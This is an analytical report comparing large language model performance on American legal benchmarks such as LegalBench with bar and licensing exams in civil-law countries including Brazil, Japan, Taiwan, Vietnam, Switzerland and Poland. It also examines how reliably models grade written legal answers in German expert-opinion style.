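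A replacement for the bar exam, the NextGen Uniform Bar Exam, had its first sitting in July 2026, when 2,640 people completed it in ten jurisdictions. NCBE expects 52 jurisdictions to use it by July 2028 (*Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination*, 2026), and the old exam ends after February 2028. Candidates must know eight subjects, and the new exam also tests skills such as legal research, negotiation and advising clients. For questions outside these subjects, NCBE supplies the statutes, regulations or cases.

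Results on these supplied-law questions should be a better guide to performance abroad than results on the rest, provided researchers report them separately. Scores on the new exam run from 500 to 750, and NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) warns against comparing them with scores from the old exam, so GPT-4's 297 has no direct equivalent on the new one.

### What LegalBench contains

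Guha, Nyarko and colleagues built *LegalBench* (2023) to test legal skills separately instead of through a whole exam. They put out a public call for tasks in August 2022, and the legal academics, practising lawyers and computational researchers who contributed became co-authors. The 162 tasks draw on 36 data collections. Some adapt existing datasets, some use material that scholars had labelled for earlier research but never released, and the team wrote others from scratch.

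Four of the six types of reasoning come from a framework common in American legal education: identifying the issue, recalling the rule, applying it to the facts, and reaching a conclusion. Guha and colleagues added interpreting legal texts and understanding legal arguments. The examples below come from the benchmark and are listed with GPT-4's average score for each type in 2023.

| Type of reasoning | Example | GPT-4 |
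|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Does a post on a legal aid forum raise a question of welfare law? | 82.9 |
| Rule-recall | What are the four requirements for certifying a class action in federal court? | 59.2 |
| Rule-conclusion | Given the rule, does the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law govern Alice's sale of her bike to Bob? | 89.9 |
| Rule-application | Explain how the rule leads to that answer | 82.2 for correctness, 79.7 for analysis |
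| Interpretation | Does this contract clause give a party the right to audit the other's records? | 75.2 |
| Rhetorical understanding | Does this sentence from a court opinion define a term? | 79.4 |

On LegalBench, GPT-4 did best when reaching a conclusion under a given rule and worst when it had to recall one, a gap of about 31 points. The tasks also differ in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that a model could handle German law much better with the relevant code section in its prompt than without it.

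Guha and colleagues tested whether models needed to be given the rule, and for some tasks leaving it out made almost no difference because the models already knew it. A high score on a task that supplies the rule can therefore partly reflect memory of American law. The same model might do worse with a Brazilian provision that it had rarely seen in training, even if the prompt included the text. A fair test of rule application would use an unfamiliar or invented rule, much as the bar exam uses the fictional state of Franklin.

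Guha and colleagues acknowledge that LegalBench is skewed towards American law, especially US federal law. Fewer tasks depend on US law than use American material. At least 105 of the 162 tasks (65%) involve finding or classifying information in contracts, merger agreements, privacy policies or company disclosures. These documents are mostly American, but a reader can usually recognise an audit clause without knowing any US law. The dozen tasks on applying rules depend much more on US law, with topics such as hearsay and the jurisdiction of federal courts. A few tasks cover law outside the US, including one on citizenship requirements in different countries and one on the outcomes of Canadian tax cases.

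LegalBench also leaves out skills central to each tradition. It has no tasks on reasoning by analogy from earlier cases, and only three tasks draw their language from statutes. All tasks are in English, none involves long documents, and every question has an answer that the LegalBench team considered objectively correct. Each task tests one type of reasoning, whereas in a lawyer's analysis a mistake in the first step carries through to the end. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) adds that LegalBench's scoring methods are limited for complex reasoning, and that benchmarks that account for differences between jurisdictions would be valuable.

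### Crowding at the top

On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The difference between the top two is equivalent to one answer in 2,000. GLM 5.3, in 27th place, scored 84.84%, which is 3.72 points below the leader.

Rank within this group is a poor guide to quality. Grok 4.6 scored 86.31%, while its successor, Grok 4.7, scored 84.39%. Gemini 3 Flash beat GPT 5.5 at a tenth of the price. In the 2023 experiments, changing the worked examples in the prompt changed scores on individual tasks by up to 20 points, far more than the gaps between today's leading models. The questions and answers have also been available to download since 2023, so models could have been trained on them.

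An average LegalBench score can hide poor recall of legal rules, the weakness that matters most outside the US. Only five of the 162 tasks test rule recall, so if every task counts equally, a model that got all of those questions wrong would lose about 3 points and could still score in the mid-80s.

Legal tests can still separate the best models if the tasks are hard enough. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 led in November 2026 on a set of full legal assignments from Artificial Analysis, such as reviewing the contracts in a company acquisition. It met 94.4% of the marking criteria, but it met every criterion without serious fabrication on only 20.8% of assignments. Small error rates add up over many criteria. If an assignment had 27 independent criteria, a model that met each one 94.4% of the time would meet them all only about 21% of the time. LegalBench cannot show this effect because its tasks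 are mostly short, and 112 of the 162 have just two possible answers.

### Which abilities could carry over

| Ability | Where US tests measure it | Likely value abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Reading legal documents | LegalBench interpretation tasks | High for similar documents in English, uncertain in other languages |
| Spotting issues | Bar essays, LegalBench forum posts | Moderate, because legal systems divide problems differently |
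| Applying a supplied rule | Performance test, LegalBench conclusion tasks | Fairly high if the model does not depend on knowing the rule already |
| Recalling rules | Multiple-choice and essay parts of the bar exam, 5 LegalBench tasks | Low, except where the rules happen to agree |

Reading is the tested skill most likely to carry over to civil law. A model that finds the termination clause in a Delaware merger agreement can probably find one in an English-language contract under Swiss law. But finding the clause isn't enough to determine its legal effect, since mandatory Swiss rules may override it.

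Issue-spotting skill carries over only partly from US law to other legal systems. Someone who has lost their disability payments has a welfare problem in both the United States and Japan, and a model should recognise it in either country. But a model trained to spot issues in American law may miss the question, which arises in German law, of whether a transfer of ownership is valid even though the sale is void.

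Applying a supplied rule resembles what a civil-law lawyer does with a code article, but the supplied text is rarely enough. A model given only section 657 of the German Civil Code would miss that Glover might have to share the reward under section 660. The bar exam's performance test avoids this problem because the examiners supply the authorities in its Library.

Recalling a common-law rule can make a model's answers worse in other legal systems. A model trained on the common-law rule on part payment of a debt may apply it to a German debtor without indicating any doubt, whereas a model that has not learned any rule might indicate the gap or look the rule up. Users are also likely to trust the misapplied rule more if the model has a higher bar exam score.

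### The case for a rough proxy

US scores still help separate strong models from weak ones. GPT-5 led both the 2025 *LEXAM* multiple-choice tests of Swiss law and a 2025 US privacy exam, while small Meta models struggled with the Swiss questions and with US state privacy law. General reading and reasoning ability probably explains much of the agreement between the US and Swiss results. That agreement does not help a buyer choose between two models at the top of the LegalBench table, because differences in their knowledge of local law could easily outweigh a gap of one or two points.

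A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot apply a short rule in English, the language in which most models do best, is unlikely to be able to apply one in Japanese. A high score shows that the model can apply such rules in English, but not whether it knows any Japanese law.

American regulators accept a general test as a substitute for testing local law. NCBE reports that candidates had transferred nearly 66,000 Uniform Bar Exam scores between jurisdictions by the end of 2024. The arrangement works because the participating jurisdictions share the common law, and some add a component on their own rules. It doesn't extend to Louisiana, which has a civil code and sets its own bar exam. A law firm in Munich could use US scores as an initial screen to rule out the weakest models before it pays German lawyers to test the others.

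## How models score on licensing exams outside the US

Several teams have tested models on the exams that lawyers, judges and prosecutors take in civil-law countries. The best models easily pass the multiple-choice part of Brazil's bar exam and reach the pass mark for lawyers in Taiwan, but miss the higher mark for judges and prosecutors there. In Japan, GPT-4.1 failed the multiple-choice test until a researcher trained it on past exams. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so newer models would probably do better.

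### Enough for a lawyer, not for a judge

Brazilian law graduates must pass the exam of the Brazilian Bar Association (OAB) before they can practise. The first phase has 80 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Candidates who get at least 40 right go on to a second phase, where they answer open questions and draft a legal document. *LegalScore* (Caparroz, Roitman and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on the first phase of ten exams from June 2021 to July 2024. The researchers entered each question separately with the same Portuguese prompt, between October and early December 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 676 of the 800 questions correctly (84.5%) and GPT-4o answered 664 (83%).

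The models passed 137 of 140 attempts. The table of scores shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo, Reka Core and the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 each failed one exam, although the paper's text mentions only two failures. About 15% of human candidates eventually pass, but they must pass both phases, and Caparroz and colleagues had not yet tested the models on the second.

Brazil's exams for judges and prosecutors were harder, and most models scored below the minimum for the first stage. The models did better on the exam for federal tax auditors, which also covers economics, accounting and languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 118 of its 140 questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 112, enough to put them at the top of the standings.

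Taiwan uses the same essay questions in its exams for lawyers and for judges and prosecutors, but weights the subjects differently. Aspiring lawyers must finish in the top third and score more than 400 points. Without the Chinese composition paper, which Chen and colleagues did not test, the threshold is about 350 points out of 900. In their June 2026 results, five of 13 models reached it. Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, scored highest, and it, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 all scored close to the average successful candidate. No model reached the threshold for the judge and prosecutor exam, which only 1–2% of candidates pass. The top 3% of candidates scored over 100 points more than Qwen. The comparison with people is indirect, because AI models graded the models' essays and official examiners graded the candidates'.

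The models ranked differently on Taiwan's 16,493 multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 81.0%, followed by GPT-5 with 76.7% and GPT-5.2 with 73.9%, while Qwen3-235B scored 69.1%. The questions come from exams for 18 professional fields, including police work and the civil service. Taiwan does not publish candidates' scores on the legal parts alone, but Chen and colleagues estimate from the overall admission marks that a successful candidate needs about 70–80%. Only three of the 13 models reached 70%.

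Multiple-choice scores can also hide large differences between models. GPT-4o scored only 2.9 points below Qwen3-235B on the multiple-choice questions, but on the essays it fully met 52 points of the marking scheme, while Qwen fully met 115. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, describes a similar pattern in research on US and Brazilian exams, where models do surprisingly well on multiple choice but struggle with open-ended tasks.

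### One Japanese exam in two formats

Japan's bar exam has a multiple-choice test and an essay test. A typical multiple-choice question lists several statements about a legal topic, and the candidate has to judge all of them to find the right answer. For *JBE-QA*, Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025) split the multiple-choice questions from 2015 to 2024 into individual statements and asked 26 models whether each one was true or false. The 3,464 statements cover the civil code, the penal code and the constitution.

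Splitting the questions shows which statement a model got wrong, but Cao and colleagues had to drop 52 questions that did not fit the format, 46 of them on the penal code. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of statements a model marked true that were true) and recall (the share of true statements it marked true). Random guessing scores about 0.49. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 0.861, when it could reason before answering and saw four worked examples. GPT-5 scored 0.794 without examples.

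The scores also depend on whether a model follows the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.055 without examples because it kept adding explanations when the prompt asked only for a 1 or a 0, and Cao and colleagues counted every such answer as "false". When given four examples, the same model scored 0.751.

True/false items make the Japanese bar exam easier because the real exam gives little or no credit for a partly correct answer. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) kept the original questions and scoring. On a four-point question with five statements, a candidate earns full marks for judging all five correctly, two points for getting four right, and nothing for three or fewer.

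Suppose a model judges each statement correctly with probability 0.72, and its errors are independent. It gets all five right about 19% of the time (0.72⁵) and exactly four right about 38% of the time (5 × 0.28 × 0.72⁴). Its expected score is 0.19 × 4 + 0.38 × 2, or about 1.5 of the four points, so 72% accuracy on individual statements yields about 38% of the points.

GPT-4.1's results are very close to this example. Its F1 on the true/false items was 0.724, but on the 2024 exam in its original form it averaged 67 of 175 points, also 38%. The exact match is partly coincidence, since F1 is not the share of correct answers and many questions are structured differently from the example. The pass mark that year was 93 points (53%), with a minimum of 40% in each subject.

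The format also changed which subject looked hardest. On the true/false items, every model scored highest or second-highest on the constitution. In the original format, GPT-4.1 earned 8 of 50 points on the constitution, compared with 32 of 75 on civil law and 27 of 50 on criminal law. This may be because the question types differ. A constitutional question that Shin reproduces requires a judgment on each of three statements, while a civil-law one gives five combinations to choose from, which makes it easier to eliminate wrong answers or guess.

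Shin then trained GPT-4.1 further (fine-tuned it) on the exams from 2019 to 2023 in their original format, which raised its average on the 2024 exam to 92.3 points. Asking the model to review its own answer and change it only if it was clearly wrong raised the average to 94.7. The lowest of three runs scored 94, one point above the pass mark. Fine-tuning on 2,770 separate true/false statements from JBE-QA instead lowered the score to 64. Dividing the work among four copies of the model trained on past exams, each with its own role, produced an average of only 75.7.

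This was a narrow pass on one exam, excluding the essays. But GPT-4.1 was not the strongest model on the true/false items. By the same arithmetic, a model that judged 86% of statements correctly would earn about 66% of the points, so a stronger model could probably pass without special training.

### Strong on constitutions, weaker on detailed rules

Models tend to score higher on constitutional law than on other subjects. In Japan, Claude Opus 4.1's best run scored 0.918 on the constitution, 0.853 on the civil code and 0.831 on the penal code. In Taiwan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 89.4% of constitutional law questions correctly, compared with 78.1% of administrative law questions. Chen and colleagues point out that a constitution has few provisions and changes little, while administrative law contains many obscure statutes that legislators often amend.

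The 290 Taiwanese questions that every model got wrong support this explanation. They covered 149 statutes, including the National Palace Museum Organization Act and an act that limits farm rents. Such rules matter in a civil service exam but may be rare in training data.

One of the Japanese statements shows how a detailed rule can override the ordinary meaning of words. A man who lives alone in a house he owns burns it down for the insurance money and endangers the public. According to the statement, he is guilty of arson of an uninhabited building belonging to another person. The statement is true because Japanese precedents treat a building as uninhabited if nobody except the offender lives there, and article 115 of the penal code treats an insured building as another person's when its owner sets fire to it. All 26 models got it wrong. Opus 4.1 reasoned that the man owned the house and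 lived in it. The question also shows that a civil-law exam can test precedent as well as the code.

Vietnamese tests assess whether a model knows an article of law separately from whether it knows when the article applies. *Benchmarking Vietnamese Legal Knowledge of Large Language Models* introduced VietLegal, a set of 10,450 items, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. VietLegal is not a licensing exam and has no human pass mark. *VLegal-Bench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version with the same number of items. A senior lawyer supervised two junior lawyers, who wrote the questions and answered each other's without seeing the original answers. They agreed on 92.4% of items before any discussion, which is the closest figure to a human score.

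The best model scored 87.91% on recalling the article that matches a term or question. The best score was only 43.83% on a separate task, predicting which article or clause applies to a short legal query. No model reached 28% on questions about which laws amend, replace or repeal others. Llama-2-13B, an old, small model that did badly on most other tasks, came first on those questions, so the models were probably guessing. Not knowing which laws have changed is a serious weakness in a country where legislators often amend the law, because a model can cite a real article that is no longer in force.

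A model can choose the correct answer on a multiple-choice exam without knowing the article of law behind it. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) therefore pairs each of 238 questions from Taiwan's 2022 and 2025 bar exams with the article that governs it, so researchers can check the answer and its legal basis separately.

### Does training on the local language help?

Developers in Japan, Brazil, Taiwan and Vietnam have trained models on local text, and it seems reasonable to expect these models to know local law better. The Japanese results provide the clearest test, because Cao and colleagues tested three general models alongside versions that developers had trained further on Japanese text.

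Without worked examples, the Japanese versions scored 0.014, 0.024 and 0.065 higher in F1 than the original models. With four examples, they scored 0.026, 0.049 and 0.111 higher. The largest gain was for Swallow-3.3, a version of Llama-3.3, but about half of it came from Llama-3.3 scoring lower with examples than without. Two models built on Japanese data from the start scored only 0.582 and 0.495 without examples, and even lower with them. The best Japanese-specialised model scored 0.731, level with GPT-4o and well below Opus 4.1's 0.861.

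Results in Taiwan are also uneven. Llama-Taiwan-70B scored 63.4% on multiple choice, ahead of the 60.5% scored by the general Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost six times as large. But Breeze-7B, another model trained on Taiwanese text, scored 39.6%, about 10 points less than the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B, and also did worse on the essays. Chen and colleagues conclude that models with more local training consistently beat larger general ones on essays and court judgments, but the results suggest that they do so only sometimes.

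In Brazil, Sabiá-3 answered 73.6% of the questions on the OAB bar exam correctly, and GPT-4o answered 83%. Sabiá-3 beat GPT-4o by nine and seven questions on two exams for labour prosecutors, but lost by 42 on a 2022 exam for federal judges. Caparroz and colleagues rank it fourth overall and suggest that local data can matter as much as a model's size. That suggestion is open to doubt because the Brazilian developers do not disclose the size of their models and Sabiá-3 had probably seen OAB questions in training. The overall ranking is also unreliable because the index for the national magistrates' exam repeats the figures for federal judges.

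Training on local law may help more than training on the local language. BloomVN-8B, a general Vietnamese model, beat Llama-3.1-8B by only about 3 points at recalling legal articles and scored 15 points lower at sorting legal questions by topic. CMC-AI-Legal-32B, trained specifically on Vietnamese law, beat the similarly sized Qwen2.5-32B by 8 points at recalling articles and 9 at predicting which article applies. But most of the researchers behind the benchmark work for the company that makes the CMC model, so an outside team should confirm the result.

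Shin's experiment suggests that practice with the exam itself can matter even more. Fine-tuning on past exams in their original format raised GPT-4.1's score by 25 points out of 175, while fine-tuning on the separate Japanese statements did not help. For a law firm's Japanese work, a Japanese model is therefore not necessarily better than a strong general one.

### Why scores from different exams cannot be subtracted

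The table gives the best result from each of the main tests.

| Place and study | Tradition | Format and size | Best score | Human pass mark | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Caparroz and colleagues | Civil law | 10 exams of 80 multiple-choice questions | 84.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 2025 |
| Japan, Cao and colleagues | Civil law | 3,464 true/false statements | F1 of 0.861, Claude Opus 4.1 | None in this format | November 2025 |
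| Japan, Shin | Civil law | 2024 multiple-choice test, 175 points | 94.7 points, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 93 points | January 2026 |
| Taiwan, Chen and colleagues | Civil law | 16,493 multiple-choice questions | 81.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Roughly 70–80% | June 2026 |
| Vietnam, Nguyen and colleagues | Civil law with socialist features | 10,450 items in 22 tasks | 87.91% on recalling articles, CMC-AI-Legal-32B | Not a licensing exam | December 2025 |

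Subtracting a model's score on one country's licensing exam from its score on another's doesn't show how much legal ability it loses abroad. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o answered 15 of 20 sample questions from the US multiple-choice bar exam correctly, or 75%. The model scored 83% in Brazil and 66.2% in Taiwan. Reading the gaps as differences in ability would mean that GPT-4o knows Brazilian law 8 points better than American law, and American law about 9 points better than Taiwanese law.

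The US figure is too imprecise to support either conclusion. It is based on only 20 questions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%, which includes both other scores. A larger sample would fix this imprecision but not the other problems.

Examiners in different countries do not write questions to a common standard of difficulty. Scores vary widely even within the common-law tradition. In *LegalScope*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that 28 models averaged 82.5 out of 100 on British exam questions and 65.7 on Australian ones, a wider gap than that between the US average of 74.0 and the Chinese average of 60.2. Exams also test different skills. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of large models, describes the US multiple-choice test as designed to assess reasoning rather than recall, while Cao and colleagues chose the Japanese one because it focuses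 on legal knowledge.

Pass marks do not provide a common scale because countries set them differently. Brazil requires candidates to answer half of the first-phase questions correctly, Japan also sets a minimum score for each subject, and Taiwan ranks candidates against each other. A model could pass in one country and fail in another because the second country admits fewer lawyers. Measuring a model's distance from the pass mark does not solve this, since scoring 10 points above it may be ordinary on one exam and exceptional on another.

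Language makes the gaps harder to interpret, though it may matter less than expected. GPT-4o's average accuracy was about the same when Chen and colleagues gave it the 2024 Taiwanese questions in English and in Simplified Chinese. English improved its accuracy on questions about a law governing officials' financial disclosures, which draws on US legislation, but lowered it in areas with local numerical thresholds, such as tax. An unfamiliar language was therefore probably not the main obstacle for this model, though smaller models may react differently.

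Contamination can raise a model's score in one country but not another. Japan, Brazil and Taiwan all publish their past exams. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of memorised answers by comparing accuracy across exam years and found little change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81.3% on the 2020 questions and 80.1% on the 2024 questions, but the model was released in September 2025, so all five years of questions could have been in its training data. Breeze-7B, released in March 2024, is better evidence because it predates many of the 2024 questions. It scored 39.8% on both the 2020 and 2024 exams.

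Nguyen and colleagues searched Google for phrases from 100 of their Vietnamese items and found possible overlap for two. This suggests that most of the questions were new, though a web search cannot show what a developer used in training.

### Rank orders on US and civil-law exams

Rankings avoid some of these problems because every model in a ranking answers the same questions. If models ranked in the same order on a US exam and a civil-law exam, a buyer in Tokyo could at least use the US ranking to choose between them. Han and colleagues ran the same 28 models on 603 US and 94 Chinese exam questions, which could test this. However, they report each model's score only for all the exams combined, and each country's score only as an average across models, so the two rankings remain unknown.

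Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o scored 81.0%, 76.7% and 66.2% on the Taiwanese multiple-choice questions. They ranked in the same order on the Japanese statements, with F1 scores of 0.828, 0.783 and 0.731, when they saw four examples and Claude could reason before answering. Without the examples, Claude would have come last because of its formatting errors. Three models are too few to establish a pattern.

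Rankings can also change within one country. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on Taiwan's multiple-choice questions, while Qwen3-235B led on the essays. GPT-5.2 scored almost 3 points lower than the older GPT-5 on multiple choice.

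## Written answers in civil-law style and how they are graded

Written exams are closer than multiple-choice exams to how a civil-law lawyer works, because candidates have to find the right code article themselves, work through its elements and justify each step. German universities teach a fixed form for such answers, the *Gutachtenstil* or expert-opinion style. The writer states a hypothesis about the legal result, defines what the law requires, compares the facts with the definition (the subsumption) and only then gives the result.

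Researchers often leave the marking to other language models, but studies of Swiss, Polish and German exams disagree about how far to trust them.

### One bicycle sale in two styles

Karl offers in writing to sell Lena his bicycle for €300. She replies that she will take it for €250, and Karl does not answer. The next day she writes that she will pay €300 after all and asks for the bicycle.

| Step | German expert opinion | American answer |
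|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis / issue | Lena could have a claim to the bicycle under section 433(1) of the Civil Code. This requires a contract of sale. Karl's letter names the bicycle and the price, so it is an offer. Lena could have accepted it. | Did Lena's bid of €250 end her power to accept Karl's offer? |
| Definition / rule | An acceptance must agree to the offer as it stands. Under section 150(2), an acceptance with changes counts as a rejection and a new offer. | A counteroffer normally ends the power to accept. In *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Columbus Rolling Mill* (1886), a railway answered an offer of at least 2,000 tons of rails by ordering 1,200, and could not accept the original offer afterwards. |
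| Subsumption / application | Lena changed the price, so she rejected the offer, which lapsed under section 146. Her second message is a new offer, and Karl has not accepted it. | Lena could argue that she was only asking for a discount. But "I'll take it for €250" proposes a different deal, as the railway's smaller order did. |
| Result / conclusion | Lena has no claim to the bicycle. | Karl probably does not have to sell. |

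Lena loses in both answers, and the steps look similar, but examiners in the two countries would object to different things. A German examiner expects the answer to begin with a claim that states who wants what from whom, and under which article. The American answer goes straight to the disputed point, assumes that Karl made an offer, and qualifies its conclusion with "probably".

An American examiner would find that the German answer discusses points nobody disputes and doesn't compare Lena with any earlier litigant. It also leaves out her best counterargument, and American law professors usually give marks for arguing both sides. (A longer German opinion would discuss the counterargument too, but only under the element it affects.) A grading model trained mostly on American exams could therefore mark down a good German answer for following the form a German examiner wants.

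The form also varies among civil-law countries. Reference answers from Zurich are sometimes just notes, with a plus sign for an element the student should affirm and a minus sign for one the student should deny. The Polish exam requires a judgment, with the ruling first and then the reasons.

### Open questions from Zurich

The questions in *LEXAM* come from 340 exams in 116 courses at the University of Zurich between 2016 and 2023. Of the 7,537 questions, some in English and some in German, 2,841 are open and 4,696 are multiple-choice. The researchers set aside 300 open questions as examples and tested models on the other 2,541. About 63% of those concern Swiss law. The rest cover subjects such as international arbitration, legal history and US business law, so the overall score does not measure civil-law ability alone.

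The table shows how eight of the 35 models scored on the open questions, out of 100. The newest of the 35 date from late 2025. The panel score is based on the lowest of the three graders' marks for each answer.

| Model tested | Panel score | GPT-4o's marks | DeepSeek-V3's marks | Qwen3-32B's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 78.1 | 76.5 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 82.2 | 74.0 | 75.7 |
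| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 55.4 | 63.5 | 58.8 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.3 | 46.9 | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 45.6 | 44.9 | 56.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 34.7 | 44.3 | 37.2 | 50.6 |

Newer models did not always do better. The Gemini 3 Pro preview scored 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Local development did not help much either. Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, scored below Llama-3.3-70B, an American model of the same size.

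*LEXAM* reports only multiple-choice scores for the newest models it tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. On questions with 16 options, where guessing would yield about 6%, they scored 52.5% and 52.4%, about nine points ahead of the next model, Qwen3.5-plus. Models released since early 2026 would probably do better.

The models' lower scores on German questions are weak evidence that language affects performance, because only nine of the 1,596 open test questions on Swiss law are in English. The separate set of 385 multiple-choice questions, all on Swiss law, has 137 in English. A single course called "(Introduction to) Swiss Law" also supplies 137 questions, so these may be the same questions. With 32 options, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 49.6% of the set's English questions correctly and 27.6% of its German ones. This gap may exist only because an introductory course is easier than tax law.

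Which legal fields models do best in depends on the question format. Models did better in public law than in criminal or private law on the open questions, but worse in public law than in private law on the multiple-choice questions with 16 options. With 32 options, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12.4% of the public-law questions right, compared with 39.6% in criminal law.

Adding answer options lowered every model's score, and it separated models that had looked equal.

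| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were less than a point apart with four options and ten points apart with 32. The lowest scores understate how well the models judge single statements, because errors add up across statements, as in the Japanese exam. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly, with independent errors, gets all five right only about 35% of the time, roughly Gemini's score.

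Very few human results are available to compare with these scores. A bachelor's-level law student answered 18 of 30 four-option questions on Swiss law correctly, and a doctoral-level jurist answered 24. The Zurich team also gave the open questions to people but decided against a direct comparison, partly because model graders agreed less with experts on human answers than on model answers. Students write concisely under time pressure, while the team had designed the grading instructions for model output. This is also a reason for caution about comparing the Taiwanese essay results with human scores.

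### Checking the Swiss graders

In one published example, two residents of Switzerland and one of France sign a contract with a clause that sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts. One of the Swiss residents wants to start arbitration against the other, and the question is whether Switzerland's Private International Law Act governs the validity of the clause. The reference answer is no, because the Swiss Federal Supreme Court looks only at where the parties to the proceedings live. The model's answer was yes and relied on article 193, which is irrelevant. The grader gave the answer 0.2 out of 1.

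The low mark is fair for the reasoning, but the grader wrongly described article 193 as a rule on foreign awards, which article 194 covers. The reference answer is also out of date. Since 2021, the test in article 176 has depended on where the parties to the arbitration agreement were based when they made it, so the French resident would now bring the case within the Act on this point. A grader that follows the old answer will penalise a model that applies the current law. *LEXAM* acknowledges that legal changes may have made some answers outdated.

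To test the graders more systematically, three Swiss lawyers with doctoral-level training, all members of the research team, independently marked the same 50 model answers from 0 to 10. Their marks differed by 1.95 points on average. For each lawyer, the researchers then checked whether that lawyer's mark or the panel's was closer to the average of the other two lawyers' marks. The panel's mark was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers.

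This is good evidence that the panel is no worse than one extra expert, but that is a low standard. By the same measure, a grader that gave every answer 3 out of 10 without reading it would have come out ahead about half the time. The 50 answers also included some from deliberately weak models. Agreeing that a bad answer is worse than a good one is easier than ranking two good ones, and a buyer choosing between leading models needs a grader that can rank good answers.

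The choice of grader can change which model scores highest. GPT-4o put Gemini 2.5 Pro four points ahead of GPT-5, while the other two graders scored GPT-5 higher. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers at least 11 points more than either of the other graders did. The researchers interpret this as bias towards itself, but the gap was even larger for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, so Qwen may just be lenient with weak answers. Taking the lowest of the three marks limits the effect of a lenient grader, but it also means that GPT-5's score of 70 is not comparable with a 70% mark from a professor.

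### A failed exam in Poland

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* is much less favourable to model graders. The exam is for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates must already have passed a professional legal exam, for example as a judge or attorney, and have at least five years' experience. After a test of 50 multiple-choice questions, they have 120 minutes to write a judgment on a set of facts.

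In 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B, a Polish model, took both parts under the same time limits as the human candidates. The models could search statutes, commentary and past rulings. The official examiners marked the results by their usual standards, and no model passed the written part. GPT-4o also marked the judgments, and its marks often differed from the examiners'. The researchers attribute the models' failure to invented content, wrong citations and weak argument.

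On 101 real cases, GPT-4.1 extracted procedural facts, such as the filing date and the fee paid, with about 98% accuracy, and a program turned them into standard sentences for the judgment. The harder part was probably the merits, where the judge has to connect the facts with the elements of a provision.

GPT-4o's marking scheme may explain some of the disagreement. The scheme allots 30 points to legal provisions, 30 to factual analysis, 20 to the structure of the judgment, 10 to the wording of the ruling, and 10 to language and style. These criteria would fit any judgment and do not list the provisions that this case required. GPT-4o apparently had no sample judgment for comparison either, so it had to judge the law from its own knowledge, which makes it easy to accept a confident citation of the wrong article.

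With three models and one case, the study is too small to show how often a model grader makes mistakes. But the exam was real and its actual examiners marked it, which is not true of the Swiss or the German research.

### German answers with and without a rubric

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on grading answers by German law students. The students wrote in expert-opinion style, and grades run from 0 to 18, with 4 needed to pass. Sixteen answers come from a five-hour mock exam in public law about a city's ban on feeding pigeons. The other 71 are take-home papers on one criminal case, in which a driver alters an inspection sticker, causes a crash and persuades her sister to take the blame for a speeding offence.

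The researchers measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa. It squares the gap between the model's grade and the examiner's, so that a four-point error counts 16 times as much as a one-point error:

κ = 1 − (sum of squared gaps) / (sum expected from pairing the same grades at random)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-5 was the best grader overall, and its results depended heavily on what the prompt contained.

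| Information given to GPT-5 | Criminal law | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Instructions and sample solution | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Instructions and rubric | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.91 |

In public law, 0.91 equals the agreement between the instructor and human assistants who used the same rubric. Nobody measured how well human examiners agree in criminal law, so it is unclear whether 0.60 is a poor result or close to the best achievable. The three Swiss lawyers agreed with each other at only 0.49, though that was on a different scale and with much shorter answers.

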